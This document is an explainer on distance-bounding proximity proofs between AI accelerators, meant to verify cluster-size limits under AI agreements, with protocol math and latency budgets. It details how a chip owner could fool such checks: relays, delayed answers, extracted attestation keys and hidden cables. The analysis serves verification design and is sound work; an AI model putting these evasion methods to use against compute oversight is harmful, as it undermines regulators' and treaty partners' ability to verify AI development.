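# Relay, distance fraud and collusion attacks on nanosecond proximity proofs between AI chips

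## Why should two chips prove that they are close together, and who might cheat?

A proximity proof lets one electronic device show another that it is within a certain distance. One device sends an unpredictable challenge, the other answers at once, and the sender measures how long the answer took. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time sets an upper limit on the distance. Cryptographers call this method distance bounding. Stefan Brands and David Chaum presented the first such protocol at the Eurocrypt conference in 1993 as a defence against relays, which forward messages between two distant devices so that they seem to be in direct contact. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) lists contactless payment cards, car keys and radio-tag door passes among the systems that relays threaten. Encryption does not stop relays, because they can forward messages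 without reading or changing them.

The same test could in principle run between two AI accelerators, which are chips built for the heavy arithmetic of AI, such as data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). A remote verifier, such as a regulator or a treaty partner, wants the result, but the owner is in a position to cheat because the owner physically holds the chips, the cables and the building. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust that others do the same. They want verification to work even against a state determined to hide a violation, and they concede that many of the technologies for it do not yet exist or have not been stress-tested.

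### Fast links and the size of a cluster

Training a large AI model takes thousands of accelerators that exchange data constantly, so manufacturers connect neighbouring chips with links far faster than an ordinary network. The largest Nvidia configuration described in *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) has 72 GPUs in one rack, and each can move 1.8 terabytes per second over the internal links. PCIe, the standard expansion bus of a server, carries about 31.5 gigabytes per second. Beyond the rack, a fast data-centre connection carries about 50 gigabytes per second (400 gigabits).

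Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) explain in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* why this matters more for training than for serving users. Copies of a model in training must exchange gradients, the corrections that each copy computes at every step. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, this means sending about 1.3 terabytes and receiving as much at each step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is on the order of 100 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 GPUs that only answers users' queries needs about 1.4 megabytes per second. In their experiment, with four older GPUs in two servers, training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text generation moved about 10 kilobytes per second. A gap that wide should persist at other scales, but better algorithms may close it. In the same experiment, a training method with infrequent synchronisation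 cut the total traffic about a hundredfold.

In January 2024, a RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed using this dependence as a control, called "Fixed Set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which chips are grouped into pods, and each chip is authorised to communicate fast only with the others in its pod. The owner can serve users or train small models on a pod, but many pods together work poorly as a supercomputer because traffic between them is very slow. The limit on outside traffic has to be severe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests 1 megabit per second instead of 400 gigabits, to make large training runs about 100 times slower.

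Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, built a maximum-cluster-size rule on this idea. Their design, FlexHEG, puts each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a secure processor that controls everything going in and out. By default the chips communicate slowly. When a user wants a small cluster, the chips confirm with one another that they have the same member list, check that the members' total computing power is below a threshold, and then allow fast traffic only among those members. Such a cluster is exempt from all other rules. The later version, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), keeps the rule and makes explicit that it requires verifying the cluster's configuration and maximum outgoing bandwidth.

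The 2024 rule relies on keys and traffic limits and does not test distance. It hardly needs to if the enclosures are not breached and every link stays within the limit. The case for a proximity proof is stronger when the limit is enforced outside the chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a pod of a few dozen GPUs whose only outside connection is a network interface with limited bandwidth. They acknowledge that an owner could easily reconfigure such a pod, and that it would therefore need comprehensive monitoring.

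Suppose an owner declares ten pods of 72 accelerators each. After the inspectors leave, the owner removes half of the chips from every rack, joins these 360 by fast links in another hall, and leaves a small box in each rack that forwards messages to the missing chips. All 720 chips still answer the remote verifier. The data centre's own software can't be relied on to reveal the move, because it learns the layout by running commands on host machines that the owner controls. Network cards and switches are only slightly more useful, since O'Gara and colleagues point out that they have information only about the devices directly connected to them. A monitoring tap on the cables between racks misses the traffic inside a rack, according to nacicankaya in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, so the remote verifier has to know which chips are on which side of the tap. O'Gara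 and colleagues list remote attestation of a pod's integrity as an open question. A timed exchange between a chip still in the rack and one of the missing chips would partly address this, because the answer would come back late.

Proximity tests solve only part of the problem, though. An owner who leaves every chip in place and runs a hidden fast cable from each rack to the next can pass every test without faking any result. The tests check where the declared chips are, which is only indirect evidence of the cluster's size.

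### What a signature leaves open

Accelerators can already identify themselves by attestation, in which a chip uses a key held inside it to sign a statement about its identity and state. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes the steps for Nvidia GPUs. The chip derives a key pair from a secret fused into it and measurements of its firmware, then signs a report with the private key. The recipient checks the signature through a chain of certificates and compares the measurements in the report with a list of permitted values. If both checks pass, a genuine chip with acceptable firmware produced the report.

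Nothing in this procedure depends on where the chip is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation for protected virtual machines certifies what code is running but "not where it is running". A signature is equally valid whichever cable delivered it. A chip 40 km away can sign a fresh challenge that the owner forwards over fibre, and the detour adds 0.4 milliseconds, which no one would notice on an internet connection.

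Fixes exist, but they suit other situations. *PRA-TLS* (2026) addresses relayed attestation, in which an attacker passes off valid evidence from another machine as the target's. Its defence relies on two protected programs deriving the same secret key if they run on the same machine. Two separate accelerators hold different secrets by design, so this defence does not work for them. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) has the organisation that manages a machine sign its processor's unique identifier and revoke the certificate when the machine is sold. Rezabek and colleagues tie the attestation to a security module that the cloud provider vouches for, and they treat the data centre as a disinterested third party with a reputation to lose. That assumption is sensible for a bank that rents servers, but wrong for a treaty partner that suspects the organisation running the data centre.

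Physical possession also puts the key at risk. Sakurai describes attacks published in 2025 in which a device inserted between a memory module and its slot let the attacker extract attestation keys on some Intel platforms. Rezabek and colleagues put the cost of such attacks under $1,000. These attacks targeted server processors, and accelerators may hold their keys differently, but Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access could extract the on-chip keys behind current location checks. They propose recognising a GPU by the peculiarities of its hardware instead, a method that reached up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. An owner who has the key can make another device pose as the genuine chip, which is called emulation, and the signature then no longer shows even which chip answered.

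### From nanoseconds to centimetres

Light covers about 30 cm per nanosecond in free space, and signals in optical fibre or copper cable cover about 20 cm. In a round trip the signal travels the distance twice. If *t* is the round-trip time, *p* the processing delay (the time between the challenge reaching the responding chip and its answer leaving) and *v* the speed of the signal, the distance can be at most

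*d* = *v* × (*t* − *p*) / 2.

Each nanosecond of round-trip time is therefore worth 15 cm of separation in free space and 10 cm in cable.

| Round-trip time, without processing | Distance by cable or fibre | Distance through free space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 10 cm | 15 cm |
| 10 nanoseconds | 1 m | 1.5 m |
| 100 nanoseconds | 10 m | 15 m |
| 1 microsecond | 100 m | 150 m |
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |

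Honest chips in a rack communicate by cable, but an owner who builds a relay can use a faster medium, such as a line-of-sight radio link. A limit meant to hold against the owner therefore has to assume 15 cm per nanosecond of round-trip time.

The time limit in a proximity test has to admit the slowest honest answer. Any permitted time that honest chips at the claimed distance do not need is slack, and an attacker can use all of it to place a chip farther away. *5G CATS* (2026), a design for locating chips over mobile networks, shows this at a much larger scale. Honest round trips on an ordinary 5G network range from about 27 to 57 milliseconds. That 30-millisecond spread corresponds to 3,000 km of fibre, which makes the test nearly worthless. On a low-latency 5G service, the variation falls to 2.60 milliseconds in simulation, or 260 km, and the system then rejects every round of a 300 km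 relay. The same arithmetic applies between two accelerators at a millionth of the scale, so a variation of 2.6 nanoseconds would hide 26 cm of cable.

A quick answer is evidence that the chips are close, because an owner can't make a signal travel faster than light. A slow answer may mean that the chips are far apart, but it may also mean that a chip was busy or that the owner delayed the answer in order to fail.

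### The parties and the attacks

The remote verifier cannot do the timing from another city or country, because random network delays are many thousands of times longer than a nanosecond. The clock has to sit next to the chips. Four parties are therefore involved: the remote verifier, the owner, a timing chip that sends challenges and measures how long the answers take, and a responding chip that answers the challenges. Distance-bounding researchers call the timing chip the "verifier" and the responding chip the "prover". Policy writers, including Harack and colleagues, use the same words for the states on either side of an agreement, which can be confusing.

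The remote verifier is in an unusual position because it relies on a signed report of a measurement made by a chip in someone else's building. A shop's card terminal normally works for the shop or its bank, which both want a correct result, and the literature mostly assumes that the timing device is honest. With accelerators, the party with a motive to falsify the measurement may own the chips at both ends.

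How the owner can cheat depends on which components the owner has subverted. In the table, an honest chip works as designed, while the owner controls a dishonest chip through altered firmware or hardware.

| What the owner controls | Timing chip | Responding chip | Attack | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cables | Honest | Honest but distant | Mafia fraud | A relay carries challenges and answers between the two chips |
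| Also the responding chip | Honest | Dishonest and distant | Distance fraud | The responding chip makes itself look near without an accomplice |
| Also the responding chip, with an honest chip near the timing chip | Honest | Dishonest and distant | Distance hijacking | The responding chip exploits the honest neighbour's timed answers |
| Also the responding chip and a device near the timing chip | Honest | Dishonest and distant | Terrorist fraud | The responding chip helps the nearby device to pass, without handing over its long-term key |
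| The responding chip's extracted key | Honest | Elsewhere, or no longer needed | Emulation | A nearby device uses the key to pose as the genuine chip |
| The timing chip or its clock | Dishonest | Honest or dishonest | Outside the usual assumptions | The owner can influence or invent the reported time |

Mafia fraud is the least demanding attack for the owner, who needs a relay and access to the cables but does not have to break into either chip. Distance bounding was invented to counter this attack. In the last row, the protocol itself offers no protection, because the owner can write the result however well the exchange between the chips works. The remote verifier cannot tell from the reported time which row applies, and has to judge that from how well the chips resist tampering.

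As of December 2026, there appears to be no published system that runs a nanosecond proximity test between two accelerators. The nearest work is *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* by Alpay and Alpay (2026), who timed rented GPUs over the internet and also measured delays inside them. The internet timings, taken from 168 measurement points, placed one GPU within 44 km of its claimed data centre. Alpay and Alpay argue that a fingerprint of the GPU's internal delays rules out a relay, because a stand-in could not reproduce it. This claim seems too strong, because the timed packets went to an open network port and the fingerprint came from a separate and much slower measurement. A machine near the claimed site could therefore answer the packets while the real GPU supplied the fingerprint from elsewhere.

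Alpay and Alpay timed memory reads inside a single Nvidia B200, which consists of two pieces of silicon in one package. A read that crossed from one piece to the other took 15.5 nanoseconds longer than a read that did not. By the conversion above, that delay would correspond to a metre and a half of cable. But the two pieces sit side by side, so nearly all of the delay is the time the electronics take to pass the request across and return the data.

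## How does a timed exchange limit the distance between two chips?

The idea of timing an identification goes back to a chess puzzle. In 1976 the mathematician John Conway described a little girl who plays two grandmasters by post without knowing the rules. She forwards each grandmaster's moves to the other, so she either wins one game or draws both. Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio applied the same trick to electronic identification in 1987 and named it mafia fraud. *Security of Distance-Bounding*, by Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, describes the first countermeasures. Desmedt proposed that a device sign its GPS coordinates. In 1990 Beth and Desmedt proposed timing the messages instead, because forwarding takes time and the delay would reveal the attack.

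### Why signatures stay outside the timed phase

The simplest version adds a time limit to an ordinary identity check. The timing chip sends a nonce, a string of bits that it will never use again, and the responding chip returns a signature or keyed hash of the nonce. A keyed hash is a short string calculated from a message and a secret key, and nobody can predict it without the key. The timing chip accepts the reply if it is correct and arrives within the time limit.

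The calculation takes much longer than the signal's journey, and its duration varies, which makes the measured distance uncertain. The survey by Avoine and colleagues describes a smart card that needs 100 milliseconds to answer, with a variation of 0.1%. That leaves 0.1 milliseconds of uncertainty, enough to hide an extra 15 km. (The survey prints 30,000 km by mistake.) An accelerator calculates much faster, but even if it needed only a microsecond, the same relative variation would leave a nanosecond of uncertainty, or 15 cm.

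The length of the calculation is a worse problem than its variation. The time limit has to allow a whole microsecond for the calculation. *So Near and Yet So Far* (Clulow, Hancke and colleagues, 2006) points out that a dishonest responding chip with better hardware could finish sooner. A circuit that computed the hash in half the time would save 500 nanoseconds, so the chip could sit 75 m farther away.

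Distance-bounding protocols do all the slow cryptography before or after the timed phase. Between a challenge and its answer, the responding chip performs one operation on one bit. This takes only a few logic gates, so faster hardware would save little time. In its much slower test, *5G CATS* similarly keeps the host's software and the PCIe bus out of the timed path by ending the radio link inside the GPU package.

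Clulow and colleagues also argue that the bits should be sent one at a time, because a dishonest chip can guess the last bit of a single long challenge and begin to answer early. The chip will guess right half the time and gain up to two bit periods, however long the message is. At one gigabit per second, that is 2 nanoseconds, enough to appear 30 cm closer. With separate single-bit rounds, the chip would have to guess correctly in every round.

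### Brands and Chaum's protocol

The protocol that Brands and Chaum presented in 1993 has a setup, a timed phase of *n* rounds and a final check.

1. In the setup, the responding chip picks *n* secret random bits, M₁ to Mₙ, and sends a commitment to them, such as a hash. The commitment does not reveal the bits, but the chip can't change them later without detection.
2. In each round of the timed phase, the timing chip sends a random challenge bit Cᵢ and starts its clock. The responding chip immediately returns Rᵢ = Cᵢ ⊕ Mᵢ. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The timing chip stops the clock when the answer arrives.
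3. In the final check, the responding chip reveals its secret bits and signs the complete list of challenges and answers. The timing chip checks the bits against the commitment, the answers against the bits, and the signature against the challenges it really sent. It also checks that every answer arrived in time.

The signature connects the timed bits to the genuine chip. Any device could return random bits quickly, but only the genuine chip can sign them afterwards. Without the commitment, the responding chip could send a random answer before the challenge arrived and then choose Mᵢ to fit.

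### Hancke and Kuhn's protocol

*An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) describes a test designed for contactless cards. Such a card may take several milliseconds to compute a hash, but the test can tolerate only tens of nanoseconds of variation, so the card calculates all possible answers in advance.

The two chips share a secret key K. In the version relevant here, they exchange nonces, and each chip feeds the key and both nonces into the same keyed hash function to produce 2*n* bits, which it splits into two *n*-bit registers, R⁰ and R¹. In round *i* of the timed phase, the responding chip looks up and returns the *i*-th bit of R⁰ if the challenge is 0, or of R¹ if it is 1, and erases the bit it did not send. The timing chip has calculated the same registers, so it can check the answers without a final message.

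Choosing between two stored bits is one of the simplest operations a chip can perform. Hancke and Kuhn propose a circuit that makes this choice without waiting for a clock tick, partly because an attacker who supplies the card's clock signal could speed that signal up.

The shared key has a drawback for arms control, which Hancke and Kuhn acknowledge. The result proves nothing to a third party who does not trust the timing device, because both chips hold K and either could forge a flawless record of an exchange that never took place. Brands and Chaum's signature solves only part of this problem. It shows the remote verifier that the responding chip took part, but not how long its answers took.

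*Survey of Distance Bounding Protocols and Threats* (Brelurut, Gerault and Lafourcade) lists 42 protocols published between 1993 and 2015, most of which keep the same outline of setup, rapid exchange and verification.

### From a round-trip time to a distance

The distance limit given earlier, *d* ≤ *v*(*t* − *p*)/2, comes from adding up the times for each part of a round trip. The challenge takes *d*/*v* to arrive, the responding chip takes *p* to process it, and the answer takes another *d*/*v* to return, so *t* = 2*d*/*v* + *p*. The chips may be closer than the limit, because a loop in the cable or a pause in the electronics adds to *t* without increasing the distance between them.

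The limit is safe only if *p* is no larger than the shortest time the responding chip could take to answer, and *v* is no smaller than the speed of the fastest signal available to the attacker. For each nanosecond that *p* is too large, the chip could be 15 cm farther away than the limit. Setting *p* to zero is always safe, but it makes an honest chip with a 5-nanosecond processing delay look 75 cm farther away than it is.

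To turn the formula into a test, the remote verifier chooses the largest acceptable distance, *d*max. The timing chip then accepts a round if

*t* ≤ 2*d*max/*v* + *p*.

Some early proposals chose a low *v* by using ultrasound, because a slow signal is easier to time. Clulow and colleagues show how a relay defeats them. The attacker places one device near each party, picks up the sound and forwards the message by radio. A lock that allows for sound to travel 3 m in each direction has to wait almost 18 milliseconds for an answer. In that time a radio signal can travel 2,600 km and back. Clulow and colleagues therefore recommend a medium in which signals travel as close as possible to the speed of light in a vacuum, and note that this counts against wires and optical fibres.

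Signals travel through the cables between accelerators in a rack at 20 cm per nanosecond, compared with 30 cm per nanosecond in a vacuum, so the test has to account for both speeds. If two chips are supposed to be within 50 cm of each other by cable and processing takes 5 nanoseconds, a threshold based on the vacuum speed would be 2 × 50/30 + 5, or 8.3 nanoseconds. An honest answer over the full 50 cm of cable would take 2 × 50/20 + 5, or 10 nanoseconds, and would fail.

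The timing chip has to allow the full 10 nanoseconds for an honest cable. If the owner uses a faster medium, that limit guarantees only that the chips are within 30 × (10 − 5)/2, or 75 cm, of each other. This is 1.5 times the claimed distance, and a better clock won't reduce it because the difference comes from the honest cable's slower speed. That seems acceptable for telling one rack from another, but not for telling one slot from the next.

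### How often can a relay guess its way through?

Suppose both chips are honest but the responding chip is in another hall. The owner puts a small device next to the timing chip. The device can forward a challenge to the distant chip, but the answer would come back too late, so the device has to answer the challenge itself.

The device can attack Brands and Chaum's protocol by waiting for each challenge and guessing the answer, which works half the time. It then forwards the real challenges to the distant chip and collects a genuine signature. But the signature covers the distant chip's answers, so a single wrong guess exposes the relay.

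The device could also question the distant chip before the timed phase begins, using challenges of its own invention. From each invented challenge and its answer it can work out Mᵢ, so it can then answer every real challenge correctly and on time. This time the signature covers the invented challenges, and each of these matches the real one with a chance of one half. Either way, the relay gets through *n* rounds with probability

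(1/2)ⁿ.

Hancke and Kuhn's protocol has no final signature, so questioning the distant chip in advance pays off. In half of the rounds the invented challenge turns out to be the right one, and the device already has the correct answer. In the other half the distant chip has erased the bit that the device needs, so the device has to guess and is right half the time. The chance per round is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and over *n* rounds it is

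(3/4)ⁿ.

Brands and Chaum's protocol needs 20 rounds to bring the relay's chance of success down to one in a million, because *n* must be at least 6/log₁₀(2) = 19.93. Hancke and Kuhn's needs 49, because *n* must be at least 6/log₁₀(4/3) = 48.02.

| Rounds | Relay's chance against Brands and Chaum | Relay's chance against Hancke and Kuhn |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 315 |
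| 49 | 1 in 563 trillion | 1 in 1.32 million |

The extra rounds hardly matter between accelerators. At 10 nanoseconds each, 49 rounds take about half a microsecond, plus whatever pauses the circuits need.

The figure of 3/4 depends on the responding chip also sending a nonce. Hancke and Kuhn describe another version in which only the timing device sends one. An attacker who could run that version twice before the deadline would send the same nonce both times, ask for R⁰ in the first run and R¹ in the second, and so learn every answer. *A Framework for Analyzing RFID Distance Bounding Protocols*, by Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, puts the relay's chance of success in this case at 100%. A fresh nonce from the responding chip prevents the attack because each run then produces new registers. This nonce can be predictable as long as it is new, so a counter is enough.

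The time limit also needs to apply to every round. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* at one point describes the test as a limit on the average response time, which would be much weaker. In a 20-round test of Brands and Chaum's type, a relay could guess ten answers immediately and forward the other ten challenges, taking almost twice the limit for each of those. The average would still be within the limit, and the relay would succeed once in 1,024 attempts instead of about once in a million.

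Transmission errors call for some leniency about wrong bits. If 1% of the answers arrive corrupted, an honest chip gets through 49 rounds without an error only 61% of the time. Hancke and Kuhn therefore let the timing device accept an exchange with at least *k* correct answers out of *n*, which raises the relay's chance to

Σ (n choose i) × (3/4)ⁱ × (1/4)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

Allowing one wrong answer in 49 rounds raises the relay's chance of passing to about 1 in 76,000. Ten more rounds bring it back below one in a million. Short cables should have error rates well below 1%, so this is mainly a problem for radio.

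A later design by Avoine and Tchamkerten, discussed in *An optimal distance-bounding protocol* (Trujillo-Rasua, Mauw and Toro-Pozo, 2016), comes close to Brands and Chaum's figure without a final signature. It arranges the prepared answers in a tree, and each challenge selects a branch, so each answer depends on all the challenges up to that point. One wrong guess in the advance questioning therefore makes the later answers unreliable too. The relay's chance of success falls to (1/2)ⁿ × (1 + *n*/2), the lowest that any protocol based on prepared answers can achieve. Reducing that chance to one in a million takes 24 rounds.

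The memory required doubles with every round. A full tree for 24 rounds has about 33 million bits, or 4 megabytes. That is far too much for a door pass but very little for an accelerator, which could load the two possible next answers before each challenge arrives.

### Eight rounds between two accelerators

In this example, 45 cm of cable connects two accelerators, A and B. They have already checked each other's attestation and agreed on a session key K. A is the timing chip and B is the responding chip. The processing delay is 5 nanoseconds and the limit is 10 nanoseconds, as above.

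A and B exchange nonces, and each computes the keyed hash of K and the two nonces. The first eight bits of the result, 10011011, become R⁰, and the next eight, 01110110, become R¹. After a fixed pause, A starts sending its challenges, 01001100. The bits in the table come from an example in Hancke and Kuhn's paper, while the times are illustrative. The last column shows the answers of a relay that sent B challenges in advance.

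| Round | R⁰ | R¹ | A's challenge | Correct answer | B's time (nanoseconds) | Relay's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.4 | 0 (wrong) |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9.7 | 1 (wrong) |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.5 | 0 (wrong) |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9.4 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.6 | 1 |

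B returns 11010111. A checks these bits against its own registers, finds them all correct, measures 9.7 nanoseconds for the slowest answer, and accepts. By the formula, B is at most 30 × (9.7 − 5)/2 = 70.5 cm away. The slowest round is the sensible one to use because a relay might have produced a quick answer by a lucky guess. The limit also depends on the assumed processing delay of 5 nanoseconds. If someone had altered B to answer instantly, it could be almost 1.5 m away and still answer in 9.7 nanoseconds.

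If B is moved to another room 20 m away and a relay in its place forwards each challenge, all eight answers are still correct. But the round trip adds 133 nanoseconds, even over a straight radio link at the speed of light. With B's 5 nanoseconds of processing, the answers arrive after 138 nanoseconds and A rejects them.

The relay can instead query B before A begins. In the table, it has sent B a 0 in every round and so collected all of R⁰. When A's real challenges arrive, the relay replies on time from this list. Its replies are correct in the five rounds where A also sends a 0 and wrong in rounds 2, 5 and 6. In rounds 4 and 7, its reply would have been correct whatever A sent, because the two registers hold the same bit there. A relay passes a test this short about once in ten attempts, so a real test would need the 49 rounds calculated above.

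### Why a slow answer is not evidence of distance

Clulow and colleagues note that an attacker who blocks a message and forwards a delayed copy can only make a device look farther away. A device that answers late could therefore be at any distance, including a few centimetres.

A timed exchange cannot prove to a remote verifier that two groups of accelerators are separate. Suppose an agreement requires 100 m between two pods, but the owner has secretly placed them in adjacent racks. When a chip in one pod challenges a chip in the other, the owner can delay each answer by about 670 nanoseconds, so the round trip takes about as long as it would across 100 m of free space. More rounds and a finer clock would only measure the false delay more precisely.

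Timing can show that two chips are far apart only indirectly, when each chip replies quickly to a different timing device. If one chip is within 2 m of a trusted timing device and another is within 2 m of a second device 100 m away, the chips must be at least 96 m apart. Alpay and Alpay use this logic on a much larger scale. Each quick reply to a measurement point at a known location confines a rented GPU to a disk around that point, and slow or indirect internet routes only make the disk larger. The timings ruled out 9 of the 11 false data-centre locations they tested, because each of the 9 fell outside at least one disk.

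The method also needs correct positions for the clocks. One of the 169 measurement points in that study had a round-trip time that was physically impossible for its registered location. Alpay and Alpay attributed this to a wrong entry by the operator and discarded the measurement.

Several clocks can also make added delay useless to the owner. The survey by Avoine and colleagues cites a result by Čapkun and Hubaux for a device inside a triangle of three timing stations. Any other position inside the triangle is closer to at least one station, so to fake a move there the device would have to shorten a measured distance, and delay can only lengthen it. Three trusted clocks around a rack could therefore fix an accelerator's position on a floor plan, and a fourth above or below them would also fix its height.

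An honest chip may fail the test because of a glitch, so its owner will expect the remote verifier to allow another attempt, and each attempt gives a relay another chance to guess correctly. Over 1,000 attempts, a relay would pass the 49-round test at least once with a probability of about 1 in 1,300. With 73 rounds, that probability would stay below one in a million.

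## How precisely can two accelerators time each other?

The eight-round example assumed that the responding chip needs 5 nanoseconds to answer. Today's accelerators take hundreds of times longer. Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every μs Matters*, bounced a single value between two Nvidia GB200 GPUs over NVLink, the company's fast link between GPUs. Their figures imply a round trip of 2,196 nanoseconds, long enough for light to travel 330 m and back.

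Propagation accounts for hardly any of this time. If the signals passed through 2 m of cable in each direction, propagation would take 20 nanoseconds, less than 1% of the total. Shen and colleagues attribute 306 nanoseconds at each end to the L2 cache, a memory that all parts of a GPU share, and 792 nanoseconds to each crossing between the GPUs. They obtained the 792 by subtraction, so it includes delays from the link's circuits, any switch on the way and anything else that held up the value. The paper uses "speed of light" figuratively, to mean the hardware's minimum delay.

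### An error budget for one round trip

A challenge bit has to travel from the part of the timing chip that created it to the link's circuits, which usually run on a different clock. A common way to hand it over safely is to pass it through two storage cells in succession, which takes between one and two ticks of the receiving clock. At 1 GHz, that is 1 to 2 nanoseconds, depending on how the two clocks line up. Four such crossings in a round trip take 4 to 8 nanoseconds, and the 4-nanosecond spread alone corresponds to 60 cm of distance.

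Chips handle data internally in words of perhaps 32 or 64 bits on parallel wires. A serialiser sends these bits down the link one after another, and a deserialiser at the other end reassembles the word. *High-Bandwidth and Low-Latency Standardized Interconnect for an Open Chiplet Ecosystem* (Das Sharma, 2023) gives their typical combined delay as more than 20 nanoseconds on the serial links of data-centre networks, and less than 10 on PCIe and on CXL, a memory-sharing protocol that uses PCIe's electrical layer. On UCIe, a standard for joining chiplets (separate pieces of silicon in one package), the delay is less than 2 nanoseconds. A round trip includes this delay twice, once in each direction.

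Error correction can add far more delay. The sender adds check bits to each block of data so the receiver can repair damaged bits, but the receiver normally has to collect the whole block first. Das Sharma puts the extra delay at over 100 nanoseconds on network links and at most 1 nanosecond on PCIe and CXL.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and others developed UALink, an open standard for links between accelerators. *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025) describes blocks of 680 bytes, including the check bits. At 212.5 gigabits per second per lane, a block takes 25.6 nanoseconds to arrive over one lane and 6.4 over four. Ethernet can interleave several blocks so that a burst of errors damages each only slightly, but the receiver then has to wait for all of them. UALink interleaves fewer blocks, which shortens the wait but weakens the protection against bursts.

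A one-bit challenge would therefore travel in a block of 5,440 bits. Avoine and colleagues consider ordinary communication channels unsuitable for distance bounding because an attacker can exploit the time taken by framing and error protection. UALink also checks each block for remaining errors and resends it if the check fails, so an occasional answer arrives much later than the rest. Optional encryption adds processing at both ends.

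Many links also pass through a retimer or a switch, which adds delay. A retimer, which cleans up a weakened signal, contains a receiver and a transmitter, so it should add about as much delay as another crossing of the link. A switch also has to choose an output port and may hold the data in a queue. On a four-lane UALink connection, a challenge queued behind one block waits up to 6.4 nanoseconds, and a challenge behind 100 blocks waits 640 nanoseconds.

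The responding chip's delay depends on where it keeps the answer. On an H800, the version of Nvidia's H100 made for China, *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports about 30 clock cycles for a read from the small memory beside each processing unit and 264 to 502 cycles for a read from the L2 cache. Moving data across a chip is slow on other designs too. *Dissecting the Graphcore IPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (Jia, Tillman and colleagues, 2019) found that a transfer between two cores of one Graphcore processor took up to 165 nanoseconds.

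The table converts each item into distance at 15 cm per nanosecond. The figures for the clock crossings, the retimer and the dedicated logic are estimates. The items overlap slightly because the link circuits include some of the clock crossings.

| Part of the round trip | Time (nanoseconds) | Worth in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm of circuit board, there and back | 0.7 | 10 cm |
| One step of the timer | 0.5 to 32 | 7 cm to 4.8 m |
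| Four clock crossings at 1 GHz | 4 to 8 | 60 cm to 1.2 m |
| Link circuits, UCIe | under 4 | under 60 cm |
| Link circuits, PCIe or CXL | under 20 | under 3 m |
| Link circuits, network type | over 40 | over 6 m |
| Error correction, PCIe or CXL | 0 to 2 | up to 30 cm |
| Error correction, network type | over 200 | over 30 m |
| One retimer, PCIe type | under 20 | under 3 m |
| Waiting behind one UALink block each way | 0 to 13 | up to 1.9 m |
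| Answer read from L2 cache at 2 GHz | 132 to 251 | 20 to 38 m |
| Answer from dedicated logic | under 1 | under 15 cm |

UALink's design target is less than 1 microsecond from request to response, with cables shorter than 4 m. A round trip through 4 m of cable takes 40 nanoseconds, so the target leaves about 960 nanoseconds for the electronics. That allowance is sensible for moving data, but a proximity test that allowed as much time would be very loose.

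### The clocks that GPU programs can read

Round-trip timing needs only one clock. Avoine and colleagues contrast it with one-way timing, in which the responding chip reports when the challenge arrived. One-way timing requires the two chips' clocks to be synchronised, and a dishonest chip can report an earlier time. *Xtrace* (2026), which presents a tool for recording what GPU programs do, notes that cycle counters are not synchronised even within one Nvidia GPU, where each streaming multiprocessor (one of a hundred or more processing units) has its own.

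An Nvidia GPU also has a global timer that gives the time in nanoseconds, but it does not update every nanosecond. *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (2024) reports that on a GH200 the reading advances in steps of 32 nanoseconds. Before the Hopper generation, the timer updated only once per microsecond unless a profiling tool was running, according to a reply in *Question about Nsight Tools Timestamping Mechanism and Clock Sources*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum.

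| Timer | Smallest step (nanoseconds) | Distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia global timer before Hopper | 1,000 | 150 m |
| Nvidia global timer, Hopper and later | 32 | 4.8 m |
| AMD constant-rate timer | 10 | 1.5 m |
| Nvidia cycle counter, successive readings on a GH200 | 3.5 | 53 cm |
| Nvidia cycle counter, one cycle at 2,062 MHz | 0.49 | 7 cm |

The two figures for the cycle counter probably measure different things. The counter advances every cycle, but a program on the GH200 could not get two readings less than 7 cycles apart. *Xtrace* reports that reading the counter takes about 10 nanoseconds, compared with hundreds for the global timer. This delay cancels out if it is the same at the start and end of a measurement.

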